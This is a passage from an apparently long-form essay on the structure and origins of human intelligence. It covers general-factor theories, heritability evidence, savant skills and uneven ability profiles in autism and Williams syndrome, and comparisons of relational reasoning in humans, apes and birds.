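Even if K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. This correlation develops as the children grow up, even though no general ability was present at birth.

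Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory instead starts from what happens during a test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes it as a new version of sampling, in which some processes serve many kinds of task and others serve only one. The widely used ones are executive processes, such as holding information in mind and keeping attention on the goal, and they act as a bottleneck. Suppose someone's executive processes are good enough for half the items on a reasoning test, and their spatial skills for 90 per cent. If each item needs both, and the two succeed independently, the person will solve 45 per cent. Perfect spatial skills would raise this only to 50. Weak executive processes also limit the person on verbal items, so their scores are low everywhere, while poor spatial skills would lower only their spatial scores.

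On this view, g results from how people perform and doesn't cause it, just as a town's average house price summarizes prices there but doesn't make any house expensive. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes between a factor that reflects an attribute inside people and one that is formed from their scores.

"More g" could mean different things under each theory. If g is a single resource, a superhuman mind could have more of it. In Thomson's model, it would need additional elements, and in mutualism, stronger links between growing abilities. In process overlap, it would need a wider bottleneck, which would help only until some narrower skill became the limit. People would still differ in degree on the tests. But in Thomson's model, a person who lacks elements that someone else has would be missing small abilities. By Adler's definition, these would be many small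 differences in kind beneath the overall difference in degree.

### Twins, relatives and genomes

Researchers can also use biology to study where the differences come from, and the oldest method is to compare twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins have more similar scores, genes probably account for the extra similarity. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the score correlations for identical and fraternal twins. With invented correlations of 0.80 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.5.

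Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a group that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of a person's intelligence comes from genes, and the figure can change if the group or its surroundings change. Deary and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about 50 per cent across studies of all ages. Estimates go as low as 20 to 30 per cent for children and reach 70 per cent or slightly more for adults. The twin method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do, which critics doubt.

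Since 2011 researchers have also compared the DNA of people who aren't related. If strangers who share slightly more genetic variants also have slightly more similar scores, the variants account for part of the variance in scores. In the early studies, common variants usually accounted for between 20 and 30 per cent. Once samples passed 200,000 people, researchers found hundreds of places in the genome associated with scores, each with a tiny effect, which explained why earlier searches for single genes had failed.

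Whole genomes now allow researchers to include much rarer variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It estimated a heritability of 0.328 for UK Biobank's short reasoning test (called "fluid intelligence"). A comparison of relatives in UK Biobank gave 0.405, but the uncertainty was large enough that the two figures may not really differ. The estimate from genomes was too high until the researchers corrected for where in Britain people were born, because neighbours can resemble one another in both ancestry and schooling.

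Some of the difference from the twin figures comes from the test itself. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test has only 13 or 14 questions and that people's scores on two occasions correlate at about 0.6. If we treat all the disagreement between occasions as noise, the heritability of what the test is meant to measure rises to 0.328 / 0.6, or about 0.55. But the same correction raises the figure from relatives to 0.68, so it doesn't close the gap between the methods.

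*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* says that both camps in the long argument about heritability agree that the genome study settled it, but disagree about the answer. People who stress genes can point out that genomes recover most of the heritability found in family studies. Their opponents can reply that the estimates are well below those from twin studies. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* sides with the opponents. It notes that three quite different methods put heritability at around 30 per cent on average across many traits, and argues that comparisons of relatives also pick up an unknown amount of shared environment.

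Parents' genes affect their children through inheritance and also through the home the parents provide. To separate the two, researchers use the fact that a parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random. A copy the child didn't inherit can affect the child only through the surroundings. Using data from 4,749 sets of two parents and a child, van den Berg and colleagues estimated that a child's own common variants accounted for 21 per cent of the variance in reasoning test scores, close to the 23 per cent they had found without this check. The estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 9 points, but they cite an earlier within-family study that found 19 per cent with a standard error below 3 points.

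The check makes a larger difference to education. In one study, the heritability of education fell from 29 to 17 per cent after researchers removed the effects that reach children through their relatives. Deary and colleagues, who cite the study, expect some of this to apply to intelligence too.

### A leaking boat that never sinks

Differences between people could come from genetic damage. Copying DNA introduces errors, some of which slightly harm the brain. Natural selection removes these errors slowly, because their carriers leave only slightly fewer descendants on average. Meanwhile, new errors keep appearing, so the population ends up with a constant mutation load, at which errors are removed as fast as they arise.

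Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Everyone is born with one new mutation that slightly harms thinking, and selection removes 1 per cent of all such mutations in each generation. The load stays constant when gains equal losses:

load = new mutations per person / fraction removed = 1 / 0.01 = 100

People then carry about 100 mutations on average. If they inherit the mutations independently, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, so roughly two thirds of people carry between 90 and 110. If each mutation lowers IQ by half a point, mutation load alone would produce a standard deviation of 5 IQ points. Since IQ has a standard deviation of 15, mutation load would account for 25/225, or about 11 per cent, of the variance.

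As with the rocket cars, this spread would exist no matter how hard it was to improve the design. AI Impacts notes that the size of the spread depends only on how often mutations occur, how strongly selection acts, and how much harm the average mutation does.

The geneticist Gerald Crabtree concluded that mutations must be slowly wearing down human intellect. Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus reply in *Our robust intellect* that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so some children inherit fewer harmful mutations than either parent, and selection can keep up with new ones. They allow that genes for the brain might carry an unusually heavy load of harmful mutations. The size of the load depends largely on how mutations combine. Selection removes them efficiently if two together do far more harm than we would expect from each alone, but if they do less harm than expected, the load grows larger before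 it levels off.

### How much of the difference is damage?

A mutation that clearly reduces the number of surviving children should stay rare. If such mutations explained most of the differences in intelligence, rare variants should carry most of the heritability, but on present evidence they don't. Across 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues accounted for an average of 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Variants with a population frequency of at least 1 per cent contributed 68 of those percentage points, and rarer variants contributed 20.

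Van den Berg and colleagues found that common variants explained 22 per cent of the variance in people's averaged scores on the reasoning test. That is about two thirds of the 32.8 per cent that Wainschtein and colleagues found for common and rare variants together, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods and samples. Rare variants had their largest share, about 43 per cent, in educational qualifications, which share many of their genetic influences with intelligence. So mutation load probably matters more for thinking than for cholesterol, but common variants still seem to account for most of the genetic variance.

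Rare variants can have a much larger effect on the few people who carry them. Van den Berg and colleagues looked for genes in which very rare, damaging variants were associated with higher or lower scores. They used data from 438,285 people, but many had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from other information. They found 26 such genes. Damage to any of them lowered scores, typically by a quarter to one standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 points on the IQ scale. More than half of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders, some of which can leave people with very uneven abilities.

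Only about 2,000 people carried these variants, less than half of one per cent of the sample. If every variant lowered a carrier's score by half a standard deviation, they would together explain about 0.1 per cent of the variance. Damage to such genes can make a person less able, but it explains almost none of the ordinary differences between people. The variants were also too rare for Wainschtein and colleagues' main analysis, which left out variants with a frequency below 0.01 per cent. When they added variants that rare, their heritability estimates changed by only about 6 per cent on average, though they warn that the methods are less reliable for such rare variants.

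A common genetic variant can still be slightly harmful. Kalinka and colleagues describe how such a variant can spread if it sits beside a very helpful one on the same chromosome, since children tend to inherit the two together. Other variants may slightly reduce intelligence while protecting against a disease. Because each common variant has such a small effect, nobody can yet say how many are slightly harmful and how many are just harmless differences.

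### Bigger brains and faster reactions

People with larger brains do slightly better on tests. In 18,426 middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, total brain volume and intelligence had a correlation of 0.276. Deary and colleagues report estimates from 0.24 to 0.39 in pooled studies, with the highest from studies that used better intelligence tests. At a correlation of 0.276, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 4 IQ points above average, and brain volume accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance in intelligence. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, but their average intelligence differs very little or not at all, so volume can't be the resource Spearman was looking for.

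Evidence from neurons is less direct. Deary and colleagues report that many of the genes linked to test scores are active in particular kinds of neuron, including the pyramidal neurons of the cortex, and that others help to build synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Small differences in these neurons and synapses could plausibly affect test scores. But the genetic variants involved probably account for very little of the variance in scores, and we can't tell how a gene affects thinking just from where it is active.

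The evidence for speed is stronger. The Psychologist gives an average correlation of −0.22 between reaction time and intelligence, which means that people who react faster tend to score higher. That average probably understates the link, because people in small studies are often too alike. In a representative sample of 55-year-olds, the correlation was −0.49 on a task with four possible responses, which means that reaction time and intelligence shared 24 per cent of their variance. Reaction time measures how quickly a whole person sees a signal, chooses a response and presses a button. It also depends on attention, so the correlation would fit process overlap about as well as a theory in which every neuron is faster.

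### Schools and homes

The environment still plays a substantial part. If heritability is 50 per cent, the other half of the variance comes from surroundings, chance and errors in the test. IQ scores also rose far too quickly over the twentieth century for genes to explain the increase, though Deary and colleagues say its causes remain mysterious. They think more able children stay in education longer, and that education in turn has a small effect on intelligence.

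Schooling could raise scores on many tests without improving any single resource, because a child who learns to read can go on to learn almost anything else. Mutualism predicts that gains in one skill will lead to gains in others this way, and Thomson expected some of his elements to come from education.

The effects of genes and surroundings also depend on each other. Kalinka and colleagues cite a 2003 study of young children in which IQ was hardly heritable among the poor. One explanation is that good genes for learning make little difference to a child who has few chances to learn. Neither genetic scores nor the parents' social and economic position are of practical use for forecasting a single child's future. In the large studies that Deary and colleagues review, scores that add up the known genetic variants predicted between 4 and about 11 per cent of the variance, roughly as much as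 the parents' position does.

### Damage, settings or different designs

If people differed mainly by damage, the most able would be those whose brains came closest to working as well as the design allows. In the invented example, a person with none of the 100 mutations would score 50 points above average, so someone could score well above the best living people. But the whole gain would come from repairing the existing design.

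The common variants fit better with a brain that has thousands of settings that each matter very little. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important settings, and everyone has an even chance of getting the helpful version of each. The average person then has 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 5,200 is four standard deviations above average, which is true of about one person in 30,000. So a very able person can have nearly the same settings as an average one and still perform very differently.

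By the same arithmetic, a person with all 10,000 helpful versions would be 100 standard deviations above average. This assumes that each version always helps by the same amount, whatever the others are. That may be roughly true within the narrow range found among living people, but no one has ever come near the far end, and a version that helps an ordinary brain could easily harm one in which everything else has changed.

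There is little evidence that the most able people have brains of a different design. A new brain part that needed many genes working together would be unlikely to last in just a few families, because each child inherits a mixture of both parents' genes and most children would get only some of the genes the part needed. Nearly everyone should therefore have the same complicated brain parts. This argument also counts against Bethe's suspicion that von Neumann, whose parents were ordinary humans, belonged to a new species.

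## Why are some people's abilities very uneven?

Despite the general factor, some people are far above average at one thing and far below average at another. They don't fit the analogy easily, because it assumes a single gap between a less able person and a more able one. If these people have the same kind of mind as everyone else, we can't conclude from an uneven profile alone that a mind works differently.

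### Same total, different profile

The Wechsler scales, the most widely used IQ tests, combine ten or more short subtests. Recent editions group these into index scores, which use the same scale as IQ. Here are two invented people:

| | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual reasoning | Working memory | Processing speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 90 | 105 | 85 | 100 |
| Ben | 85 | 115 | 95 | 105 | 100 |

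Test makers calculate the total score from the subtests, but the average is close enough here. Ana scores 35 points higher than Ben with words, and Ben scores 25 points higher with shapes, so neither is better at both.

Smaller gaps of this sort are normal. Suppose two indexes correlate at 0.6. The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.6) = 13.4

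so about 26 per cent of people have a gap of 15 points or more in one direction or the other. Four indexes make six pairs, which gives each person more chances of a large gap. *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* used the correlations from an adult Wechsler test to simulate how often this happens. It found at least one gap of 15 points in 49 per cent of people, of 20 points in 35 per cent and of 25 points in 16 per cent.

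Some of this unevenness is measurement error, which affects the gap between two scores more than it affects either score. If 90 per cent of the variance in each score is real and the scores correlate at 0.6, only 75 per cent of the variance in the gap is real ((0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)). Children with an unusual gap often don't have it when they take the test again.

Larger gaps occur among people with specific learning disorders. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?* reports differences of up to 50 points between index scores in university students with such disorders. As a group, the students did not lean towards verbal or non-verbal reasoning, because one student's strength cancelled out another's weakness.

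### Calendars and cityscapes

In savant syndrome, someone with a developmental condition has a skill far above their general level of ability. The skill is usually in music, art, arithmetic, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any date). *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* reports that about half of savants are autistic, and mentions a few people who acquired a skill after a brain injury or disease. Prodigious savants have a skill that would be remarkable in anyone. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws extremely detailed cityscapes from memory.

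The rarity of savant skills depends on how we define them. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) collects estimates for autistic people that range from about 10 to over 70 per cent. The low figure comes from a postal survey that asked parents about any "special abilities". The high figure is for memory alone, in 51 young children whose parents judged whether it was unusually good. In their own sample of 254 autistic people, Meilleur and colleagues found that 62.6 per cent had, now or in the past, at least one skill that parents placed above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age. A child who reads early can meet this definition and later lose the advantage as other children catch up, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many people could match Wiltshire.

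Savants usually have an outstanding memory, but only within their area of skill, which is what we should expect if the memory comes from practice. Memory athletes, who have no developmental condition, learn thousands of digits of pi through memory techniques and thousands of hours of training. But rote memory doesn't explain everything savants can do. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, a savant calendar calculator can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday of 31 July 1914. Someone who had only memorised dates one by one should take much longer to list the years.

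The calendar is quite regular. In any year that isn't a leap year, 1 October comes exactly 39 weeks after 1 January, so each date in October falls on the same weekday as the same date in January. Hughes and colleagues taught three such rules, covering only 2015, to 13 autistic adults with other savant skills, 10 autistic adults without any and 35 people who had neither autism nor a savant skill. After about 35 minutes of training, the savants got roughly 74 per cent of the test questions right and the non-autistic group 77 per cent. The autistic adults without savant skills got 58 per cent, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

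The savants took longer, at about 18 seconds on the harder questions against 12 for the other two groups. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers. They may also have found the questions harder, although they had done as well as the others on a test of mental arithmetic. Still, an ordinary adult can learn the basics of a famous savant skill in half an hour. The experiment was too short to show whether practice would take the same adult from handling dates in one year to handling any date in a century.

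Allan Snyder, a scientist in Sydney, proposed that everyone has savant skills but that a healthy brain normally prevents people from using them. In 2003 he and his colleagues tried to release these skills in 11 students by directing magnetic pulses at the left side of the brain. Four changed their style of drawing. The next year another team tried a wider range of tasks and reported improvements in 5 of 17 volunteers. Most people in both experiments showed no effect, and people tend to get better at a task when they repeat it, so a few improvements in such small groups are weak evidence for a skill hidden in everyone.

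### Two tests that disagree

Most autistic people have no extraordinary skill, but many have uneven test scores, and how able they seem depends on the test. Wechsler tests rely heavily on spoken instructions, and several subtests require spoken answers. Raven's Progressive Matrices has 60 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing, which the person picks from a set. It needs little spoken instruction and no spoken answers, and psychologists consider it one of the best single tests of reasoning.

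*The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) describes the group's earlier finding that autistic children and adults scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on Wechsler tests. Near the middle of the range, that is about 12 IQ points. Non-autistic people had no such gap.

Later studies have only partly confirmed this. One found higher Raven's scores in a large population-based sample of autistic schoolchildren. Another found a relative advantage on Raven's only in autistic people whose Wechsler IQ was below 85. Soulières and colleagues tested people with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people whose speech had developed on time. The adults with Asperger syndrome averaged the 74th percentile on Raven's and the 47th on the Wechsler test, a gap of 27 points. Non-autistic adults also did better on Raven's, by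 12 points, so the gap in the Asperger group was only 15 points larger. A table in the same paper gives that group's Raven's average as the 68th percentile, which would reduce the difference to 9 points. Among children, the gap was no larger in those with Asperger syndrome than in others.

The gap could mean that Wechsler tests underestimate autistic people. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* compares them with children with impaired hearing, who score in the average range on Raven's but in the range of intellectual disability on the verbal part of the Wechsler test. Alternatively, Raven's might overestimate autistic people because it suits a talent for visual patterns. Soulières and colleagues reply that people with Asperger syndrome usually do best on verbal subtests and have no special strength in spatial ones, yet the adults still did better on Raven's. That is a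 reasonable answer for the adults, but it doesn't explain the children's result.

Two editions of the same test can give different pictures of people's abilities. *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum* (Nader, Jelenic and Soulières, 2015) compared two groups of children with similar ages and total scores, one that took the third edition of the Wechsler test for children and one that took the fourth. The fourth edition replaced several timed tasks with untimed puzzles.

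| Group and edition | Verbal | Non-verbal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic, third edition | 88.9 | 94.9 | 90.6 |
| Autistic, fourth edition | 85.6 | 105.8 | 90.7 |
| Asperger, fourth edition | 110.5 | 101.3 | 98.3 |
| Typical, fourth edition | 103.3 | 105.2 | 103.3 |

The autistic children's totals are almost identical, but the gap between verbal and non-verbal scores grows from 6 points to 20. In the Asperger group, which had only 15 children, the gap is in the opposite direction. Of the 42 typical children who took the fourth edition, 18 had a gap of more than 12 points in either direction.

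The autistic pattern doesn't hold in every sample either. In *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder of All Ages*, verbal and non-verbal scores were almost equal, and the children's clearest weakness was processing speed. So there is no single autistic profile to explain, although autistic people's scores seem unusually sensitive to the choice of test.

### When genes are missing

Nobody has found a single cause for the profiles seen in autism, but the cause of Williams syndrome is known. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* attributes it to the deletion of 26 to 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, which occurs in about 1 in 7,500 births. People with the syndrome usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. They often speak fairly well and are good with faces, but have great difficulty with spatial construction, such as copying a pattern with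 blocks.

An early study presented three adolescents with Williams syndrome as evidence that language can develop separately from the rest of thinking. According to *Williams Syndrome As a Model for Elucidation of the Pathway Genes*, the syndrome attracted neuroscientists as a way to study whether the mind is built from modules, parts that each do one job, such as language, more or less independently of the others.

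Later research made the contrast much less clear. *Explicit Oral Narrative Intervention for Students with Williams Syndrome* describes studies of French, Italian and Spanish speakers with the syndrome that challenged the claim that their language was intact. *Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that language in Williams syndrome is strong relative to the person's other abilities, but may still be below the typical range for their age. Language skills are also uneven. *Distinct neuroanatomical and neuropsychological features of Down syndrome* lists problems with understanding grammar and with the social use of language, alongside relatively good vocabulary.

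The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to the idea of a normal brain with one module removed. That idea comes from adults with brain injuries, who can lose one ability and keep the rest because their brains had already developed. A child with Williams syndrome has lacked the genes since conception. She thought that specialised systems form gradually during childhood and that each ability affects how the others develop. The deletion therefore changes the whole course of development, and an ability that looks spared in an adult may have developed by an unusual route.

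She and her colleagues supported this in 1999 with a study of toddlers. Those with Williams syndrome understood about as few words as those with Down's syndrome, although adults with Williams syndrome have much better language than adults with Down's. If the deletion had simply left a language module intact, the toddlers with Williams syndrome should already have been ahead.

Some people are missing only part of the stretch of genes usually deleted in Williams syndrome, and researchers compare their abilities to find out what each gene does. *Genetic contributions to visuospatial cognition in Williams syndrome* (Broadbent, Farran, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues, 2014) reports that these cases have been informative but that the genes' combined effects are still unclear. So even when the deletion is known, nobody can explain how a missing gene leads a person to copy a pattern badly.

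### Detail, practice and trade-offs

Many autistic people are good at copying patterns with blocks, a task that is very hard for people with Williams syndrome. One explanation is weak central coherence, a reduced tendency to combine details into a whole. A person who sees the separate pieces more readily than the whole pattern can easily tell which block goes where. A rival explanation is that autistic people perceive details better and are no worse at combining them.

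To decide between these explanations, researchers reversed the task. They showed people a pattern already divided into blocks and asked them to match it to an intact one, which requires seeing how the pieces form a whole. *Abstract Spatial Reasoning as an Autistic Strength* reports that autistic people still excelled. High scores on Raven's also count against weak coherence, because the harder puzzles require combining several rules, as *Functional Alterations in Neural Substrates of Geometric Reasoning* points out.

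Better perception doesn't obviously explain savant skills, though. Meilleur and colleagues tested how well people could tell two pitches apart and copy difficult block patterns. They counted a score as a "peak" if it was at least one standard deviation above the person's own total on the Wechsler intelligence test. By that measure, 57.5 per cent of autistic participants and 13.2 per cent of others had a peak on at least one task. But the autistic group had lower Wechsler totals, so they could reach a peak with a lower score. When the researchers compared the task scores themselves, the autistic group was clearly better at pitch, but its lead with the blocks could have been due to chance.

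The study didn't establish that a good ear for pitch predicts a talent for music either. It estimated that the odds of a pitch peak were about 20 times higher among people with a musical talent, but with only about 40 autistic participants, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out there being no link at all.

Practice driven by intense interest would explain why savant skills are so narrow, but not why some people practise so much. Some people may pay less attention to social life, which leaves them more time and attention for other things, or they may feel a strong need to get things exactly right. Hughes and colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with savant skills and 36 without. The two groups had similar scores for social skills and communication, which is evidence against the first explanation. Savants agreed more with statements about worries and getting things "just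 right", which supports the second. An earlier study found no difference in repetitive behaviour, but it used only five questions, which mixed several traits.

Hughes and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their traits and skills, and had no comparison group of exceptionally skilled people without autism. Concert pianists might give the same answers about getting things just right. If so, the answers would be evidence about expertise in general rather than about savants.

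Studies of autistic people with special skills offer evidence against a trade-off, in which people gain one ability at the expense of others. A trade-off should make them do worse elsewhere than autistic people without such skills, but Meilleur and colleagues found that they scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on both Raven's and the Wechsler test. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* notes that autistic people with special abilities also tend to have better social skills.

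The definition of savant syndrome can create a false impression of a trade-off between abilities. A person counts as a savant only if they have both a great skill and a disability, so a study of savants excludes an equally gifted musician who has no disability. Anyone who looks only at savants will find great skills alongside serious disabilities, even if the two are unrelated in the general population.

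### One plan or several?

The same point supports the objection that "savant" turns ordinary variation into a medical category. Many people have uneven abilities, and the share of autistic people who count as savants varies about sevenfold with the definition. Older labels such as "idiot savant" and "splinter skills" also imply that the skill isn't a sign of real intelligence. Meilleur and colleagues use "strengths" and "talents" to avoid such assumptions. Hughes and colleagues defend savant syndrome as a legitimate subgroup of autism because savants differ from other autistic people in skill, sensory sensitivity and interest in systems. But these traits come in degrees, and a difference between two groups' averages doesn't show where to draw a line between them. The objection is persuasive for a child who reads early. An extraordinary skill isn't necessarily a symptom either, but the objection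 is weaker for someone like Wiltshire, whose skill is extraordinary by any definition.

If two people differ in kind whenever their ability profiles cross, people with uneven abilities certainly differ in kind from others, but so do Ana and Ben. Abilities that one group has and the other completely lacks are much harder to find. People with Williams syndrome are poor at spatial construction but not incapable of it, and ordinary adults can learn to calculate dates. Wiltshire draws skylines from memory far better than others do, but most people can remember something of a skyline and draw it badly.

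A brain-imaging study by Soulières and colleagues is better evidence for a difference in mechanism. Autistic people solved Raven's puzzles as accurately as others but 23 to 42 per cent faster, with more activity in visual areas and less in parts of the frontal lobes. However, the researchers had matched the groups on total Wechsler scores. If Wechsler tests underestimate autistic people, the autistic group may have been more able from the start, which could explain the speed.

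The puzzles that were hard for autistic children were also hard for other children, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two groups. This suggests that both groups solve them in much the same way, but it isn't conclusive, because a puzzle with more rules is likely to be harder by any method.

The abilities of people with uneven profiles also seem to be organised in the usual way. In *Does Scatter Matter?*, Slaughter analysed the scores of 1,211 people referred to a university clinic, about half of whom had large gaps between their index scores. Even in the uneven half, the tests formed the same four groups, with a strong general factor above them. Everyone in the study could take a standard test at a clinic, so the result may not apply to the most unusual savants.

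On this evidence, most people with uneven abilities have brains with the same basic parts as everyone else's, though Karmiloff-Smith's work gives good reason to think that those parts can develop along different routes. This limits what human savants can teach us about the AI systems that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls "savant", because a machine with equally uneven abilities need not have any of those parts.

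## Do humans differ from other apes in degree or in kind?

We can't learn much about very large gaps between minds by comparing people, because all people belong to one species, however uneven their abilities. The best example of a large gap between related minds is the gap between humans and other apes. Arguments about superhuman AI often rely on it. Yudkowsky's diagram, for example, puts a chimpanzee on the same line as Einstein. If chimpanzees are just less able than humans at the same things, a superhuman AI could be further along that line. But if humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, there may be another threshold above us.

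Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference was "one of degree and not of kind". *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) quotes this phrase and argues that he was wrong. Both sides accept that the gap is huge. *why are we so odd?* (Penn, 2011) quotes passages where Darwin calls it "enormous", even between the most advanced ape and the people he considered least civilised. He thought it would remain "immense" even if someone improved an ape as much as dogs have changed from wolves. Darwin's claim was that other animals have at least the beginnings of human mental abilities. On Adler's definition, a single human mental ability that they completely lack would refute it.

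### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues think they have found such an ability. Even pre-school children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest looks nothing like a doghouse, so the child has to compare how each animal relates to its home. According to them, many animals can perceive relations, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. They think that grammar, maps, logic and the understanding of hidden causes all depend on this ability, though each also needs others.

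The usual test for animals is relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair of identical shapes, AA, and chooses between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its two shapes are also identical. If the sample is EF, the animal should choose GH over JJ. The right pair shares no shape with the sample, so the animal can't find it by looking for a familiar shape. By 2008 chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla had passed this test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons had passed it with larger groups of shapes.

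Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass without any idea of sameness, just by judging how varied each group looks and picking the one that is about as varied as the sample. Researchers can measure variety as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the items that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4. Two different icons have an entropy of only 1, so an animal that relies on variety should find them harder to tell from an identical pair.

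A 2001 experiment fits this prediction. Two baboons and two people learned to match groups of 16 icons, and the researchers then cut the sample group to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were identical, but did no better than chance when they were different.

Other baboons had learned to judge whether two objects were the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or both were not. They needed another 14,576 trials on average to get 80 per cent right with new objects. An animal with a general idea of sameness should have needed far fewer.

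The best evidence for true analogy in an animal came from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as symbols. In 1981 researchers reported that she could recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody has replicated this finding. In later tests with geometric shapes, Sarah was tracking how many features had changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading.

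Penn and colleagues also suggest harder tests that could provide evidence against the theory. In one study, chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model, then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six of seven did better than chance. When the hiding places looked alike and differed only in position, just two of the seven did, and they could have learned the four positions over time because the positions never changed. If a chimpanzee still succeeded when the hiding places moved on every trial, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

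### What crows and baboons can do

Several later experiments used pairs of items instead of large groups. In *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems*, Fagot and Thompson found that 6 of 29 baboons learned the task. Five of the six could also do it with new shapes, even when the wrong pair contained a shape from the sample, and could still do it a year later. *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* tested whether baboons were judging variety or using the categories "same" and "different", and concluded that they were using the categories.

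The most surprising results came from birds. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) taught two hooded crows to match single items by colour and shape, and groups by number. They then showed the crows pairs of items for the first time. Each session had 36 trials in which the correct pair physically matched the sample pair, and 12 in which only the relation between the two items matched. On the relational trials the crows got food whatever they chose, so the rewards couldn't teach them the answer.

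The crows did this with size, then shape, then colour. In the first session of each, they got 56 of 72 relational trials right (77.8 per cent), where guessing would give about 36. They did no worse on these than on the physical matches, where they got 72.7 per cent right. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues later reported in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that parrots could also do relational matching without training on it.

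Smirnova and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that relational reasoning is no longer uniquely human. A pair of shapes is either varied or not, so a crow could pass their test if it were good enough at judging variety. The researchers also warn that crows may not process the relations as humans do. Moreover, sameness is a symmetrical relation, whereas in most analogies the two things play different roles, like a bird and the nest it lives in. None of these experiments tested whether an animal can match such roles, so they don't refute the narrower claim by Penn and colleagues.

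Still, researchers have drawn such a line in the wrong place before. The first reports suggested that only chimpanzees with language training could pass relational matching, but then other apes, monkeys, crows and parrots passed too. Recursion, the nesting of one structure inside another of the same type, has a similar history. Some linguists and biologists had proposed that it was the only part of language unique to humans. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* describes two carrion crows that learned to peck four brackets in a nested order, such as { ( ) }, and then had to order new combinations of brackets. Random pecking would produce a given order about 4 per cent of the time. Ordering four brackets is much simpler than forming a human sentence, but the result makes it harder to claim that other animals have no capacity for recursion.

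Experience may also explain part of the gap. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might develop more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that lead to it in children. *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?* (Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues) suggests that the birds' success may depend on how they first learned to match single items. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) accepts that animals can't handle roles and rules as humans do, but asks whether this difference comes from our external symbols, such as words, rather than from a different kind of brain.

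*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) also attributes the apparent break to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Penn and colleagues agree that every biological difference is ultimately one of degree, and that gaps appear between living species because the intermediate forms have died out. If all our ancestors were still alive, we might find no generation in which reasoning about relations began. Living humans and chimpanzees could then differ in kind even though no child ever differed in kind from its parents.

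### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should be ahead on most mental tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes. Others were social, such as learning from a demonstration or working out what someone was trying to do.

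| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward as it changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
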